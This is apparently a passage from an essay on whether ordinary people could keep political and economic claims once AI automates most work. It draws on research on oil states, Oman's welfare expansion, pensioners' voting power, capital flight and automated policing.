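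Governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay them, such as the very old, so losing the financial motive would not by itself end public support. Voters would also have to lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how that could happen even if elections continued. States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and write and apply laws. All of these people can resist, but machines that followed orders would not. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces held back while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

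Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate this work for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with other countries. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. A government that could predict protests and head them off would have less reason to listen to citizens. Owners might also lose control, because companies that let AI systems make their decisions could outcompete those that kept people in charge. In that case, control would pass to the owners, as the pessimistic argument concludes, but only as a stage on the way to something worse for everyone.

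These forecasts describe a kind of state that has never existed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. The historical part of the argument is also incomplete, because rulers and slave owners have often depended completely on people's work without giving them any influence. Workers' power in the twentieth century must have come from more than their usefulness.

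### What oil income did to governments

Governments funded by oil come closest to the situation Drago and Laine describe, since they can operate without taxing anyone's work. Researchers disagree about whether this weakens democracy. Oil states are less democratic on average, but some would probably have been undemocratic without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore followed each country over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with less democracy.

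In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. In between, governments in developing countries had taken control of oil income that used to go largely to foreign companies. Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion after filling gaps in the data with statistical estimates. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), Ahmadov combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied widely between regions and between countries with different institutions.

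The change in the 1970s suggests that the harm comes when the income goes straight to the government. Most income from AI now goes to private companies, which the government has to tax like any others and which can lobby against those taxes. A state that took half the stock of its AI companies, as Senator Sanders proposes, would depend less on voters' consent to taxes for its income. That is a reason to limit how much of a public fund's income politicians can spend, as Norway does.

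Most of this research is about whether oil keeps dictators in power, but rich countries already have elections. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, look more directly at what oil does to an existing democracy. They studied 12 countries after the peak of oil discoveries, when new finds start to dwindle and leaders may want to guard what is left. They compared each country with a weighted mixture of other countries that had resembled it beforehand. On average, a country's democracy score was 8% lower than the mixture's. In India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, the score did not change significantly.

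This is only weak evidence that strong institutions survive. Oil was never a large part of India's economy, so the government could not have lived on oil revenue. Venezuela had elected governments and large oil revenues for four decades before an elected president, Hugo Chávez, used his popularity and the oil money to weaken the courts and the opposition.

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with capable officials and little corruption, and its voters have kept control of the money. But the government also taxes wages heavily, so it still needs workers. Norway's example therefore doesn't show whether voters could keep control if nobody had a job.

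The Gulf monarchies give their citizens cheap energy, free services and often government jobs, but do not let them choose the government. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes Jim Krane's finding that these governments had cut subsidies and raised taxes, although scholars had long assumed that citizens gave their loyalty in return for such benefits. Kuwait's elected parliament often resisted these cuts until the emir suspended it in 2024. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work in private companies, yet they receive few of the benefits, which depend more on citizenship than on work.

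Some rulers with oil give their people almost nothing. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had been desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

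Oman's rulers became generous because they feared being overthrown. Sultan Said spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence and less than 1% on education, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. A rebellion in the south turned into a movement to overthrow the monarchy, and in 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 within months, and schools increased from 3 to 68 in three years. Oil revenue could pay for both schools and the military, so Qaboos also kept up military spending, and he had defeated the rebels by 1976.

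Eibl and Hertog found the same pattern in a worldwide comparison. In oil-rich countries, organised movements that tried to replace the central government were followed by better health and schooling over the next 15 years. Secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than in comparable countries without such a threat. Movements for regional independence had no consistent effect, and neither did threats in countries without oil, where governments had less to give.

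Omanis won public services from a ruler who did not need their work, which is evidence against the fourth step. Drago and Laine doubt that threatening a ruler would help people in an automated economy, because a ruler who buys off a threat still has no lasting reason to care about them and can return to repression. Eibl and Hertog partly answer this with evidence that welfare programmes tend to survive, because cutting them gives opponents a cause. Drago and Laine's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might let a ruler detect and defeat a movement like Oman's before it became frightening.

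### Pensioners and others who cannot strike

Pensioners in democracies are entitled to large public benefits, although they have no jobs to strike from and nobody fears that they will revolt. Bruenig's case for the ordinary welfare state relies heavily on people like them.

The main power of people without jobs is voting. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. In July 2024 the British government announced that it would stop paying a winter fuel allowance of up to £300 to about ten million pensioners. After a year of anger and bad election results, but without a strike, it restored the payment to roughly three quarters of them.

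Pensioners probably win more because they follow politics and vote than because workers back them, though workers do have parents and expect to be old themselves. When Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67 in 1983, it exempted everyone over about 45 and cut benefits only for younger workers. If the system depended mainly on workers protecting their own future pensions, Congress should have found those pensions harder to cut.

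Groups that voters do not expect to join, or that have not paid in, have more trouble winning and keeping benefits. In 2021 Congress increased payments to families with children and included parents with no earnings. It let the increase lapse after a year, and the child poverty rate, counting such payments as income, rose from 5.2% to 12.4%. Children cannot vote, and several lawmakers objected to paying parents who did not work.

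Early in automation, displaced workers would also be a minority in need of allies. If ten people in a hundred have lost their jobs for good, and the other ninety pay a tax to give each of them half a wage, the tax comes to about 5.6% of pay. A worker who expects to spend 30% of the coming years out of work would gain on average about 15% of a wage and pay about 4%. A surgeon who expects to be out of work only 2% of the time would gain 1% and pay more than 5%. In this example, anyone who expects to be jobless more than 10% of the time would gain more than they pay. Workers who fear for their jobs can therefore support the displaced, as workers who expect to grow old support pensioners, but only if the fear is widespread.

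Under full automation, displaced workers would be the majority and would not need this sympathy. In the 60-person economy, 54 people could outvote the six richest. Yet most Americans already own very few shares, and they have not voted to take a much larger part of the profits. Some fear that higher taxes would reduce employment, some think the owners earned their money, and wealthy donors have political influence. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect. If machines did the work, governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to reward effort, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

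Other levers also survive the loss of a job, though most are weaker than voting:

- **Courts.** Judges can enforce a right that the law already grants. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that paying into Social Security gives workers no fixed right to a pension, and Alaska's court let the governor halve the oil dividend. Neither group could rely on a judge to restore what politicians took away.
- **Boycotts.** Customers can refuse to buy, but only in proportion to what they spend. In the 60-person economy with 940 machine units, a boycott by the entire poorer nine tenths would touch only about an eighth of the economy, and they would be giving up food and electricity to do it.
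- **Legal protection.** Owning a data centre means that courts, registries and police treat it as yours. Owners need this protection against thieves, foreign governments and one another, so a government can charge for it even if it needs no workers. This helps people without jobs only if they have some hold over the government.

Trammell and Patel note that many people may still be able to cause destruction after they are no longer needed for production. They hope societies can find a safe equivalent that gives ordinary people enough power to demand a say in laws, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now maintain by going to the gym. They do not describe what the political equivalent of the gym would be.

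### Owners who leave, and automated policing

Even a government that wanted to tax owners could fail if they moved their investment abroad. Factories seldom move, but machines wear out, and owners can build the replacements elsewhere. Suppose an owner has equal investments in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The owner leaves the existing machines in place and puts all new investment in the other country. If the machines earn 5% a year, the owner's holdings in the low-tax country become twice as large as those in the high-tax country in about eight years. If they earn 100% a year, as Trammell and Patel think they might after full automation, it takes about seven months.

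Trammell and Patel give other reasons to expect more of this. A factory that needs no skilled workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps into international waters or space. Governments can now punish tax havens fairly cheaply, because havens have few people and therefore small economies. If capital alone drove growth, a haven could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. International agreements are possible but hard to maintain. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own companies.

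Some taxes fall on people and places instead of machines. Owners cannot move land out of Paris to avoid a tax on it. They pay a consumption tax where they live and spend, so they would have to emigrate to avoid it, though it would not reach profits that they kept reinvesting abroad. A public fund can also hold foreign shares, as Norway's does, and receive dividends wherever the companies put their machines. These measures would leave governments with a good deal of revenue, but a country that relied on taxing the machines inside its borders could quickly lose much of its revenue.

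Automated policing is a more basic threat, because it could remove the need for anybody's consent. Police forces and armies belong to states, not to the company owners who control the machines in the pessimistic argument. An elected government that lost an election could refuse to hand over its automated police, and there would be no soldiers to disobey it. Owners could gain control by capturing the government, and officials could take it for themselves, as ruling families in the Gulf did with oil. Laws that require human officers to approve arrests or the use of force would keep some people in a position to refuse. They would also make policing more expensive, and governments that feared a rival or a crime wave would be tempted to drop them.

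### Claims won before and after workers lose their place

In the first version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected societies to settle into a lasting outcome within one to five years after AI became better and cheaper than people at most work. Nobody has data that could support this estimate, but there are good reasons to think people would find it easier to defend an existing claim than to win a new one.

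In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who already vote can set taxes every year without threatening anyone. If automated policing then made revolt impossible, they would still receive 16, while people without a vote would be stuck at 10. Existing programmes also have defenders, including the people who receive the money and the officials who pay it, and a government would have to end the programmes in public. Norway was a democracy before it had oil, whereas the rulers of most oil states had the income before anyone could vote on it.

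Workers would have the most bargaining power shortly before full automation, when wages peak in Korinek and Suh's scenario and a general strike would be very costly to owners. But workers would also have the least reason to feel threatened then, and might prefer higher pay to a constitutional change or a stake in a public fund.

The legal form of a claim to income affects how long it lasts. Alaska's politicians have not spent the oil fund's principal, which the constitution protects, but they have cut the dividend, which only ordinary law protects. A constitutional right to a share of the fund's income would probably have protected the dividend better but left less money for schools in years when oil prices fell.

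People without jobs can rely on the vote to make owners share only if they cannot lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes they cannot because, they argue, it is difficult to exclude people once they vote and have formed parties. France, which their paper discusses, is a counterexample. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 its parliament took the vote from 2.8 million men, mainly by requiring three years' residence in one place, which many workers who moved to find jobs could not prove. President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power the following year. He restored universal male suffrage and then ruled for almost two decades, holding elections in which officials openly promoted the government's candidates. This happened without AI, but it is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear AI could cause.

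People in countries with few machines have a further problem because their votes count only at home. A former call-centre agent in Manila can help choose a government that taxes what people buy in the Philippines, but not one that taxes the profits of an American AI company. If most of the world's production moved to countries whose voters had no obligation to Filipinos, one of the Philippines' few remaining claims on that production might be foreign shares that a national fund had bought while Filipinos still earned wages. That claim would last only as long as foreign courts honoured it.
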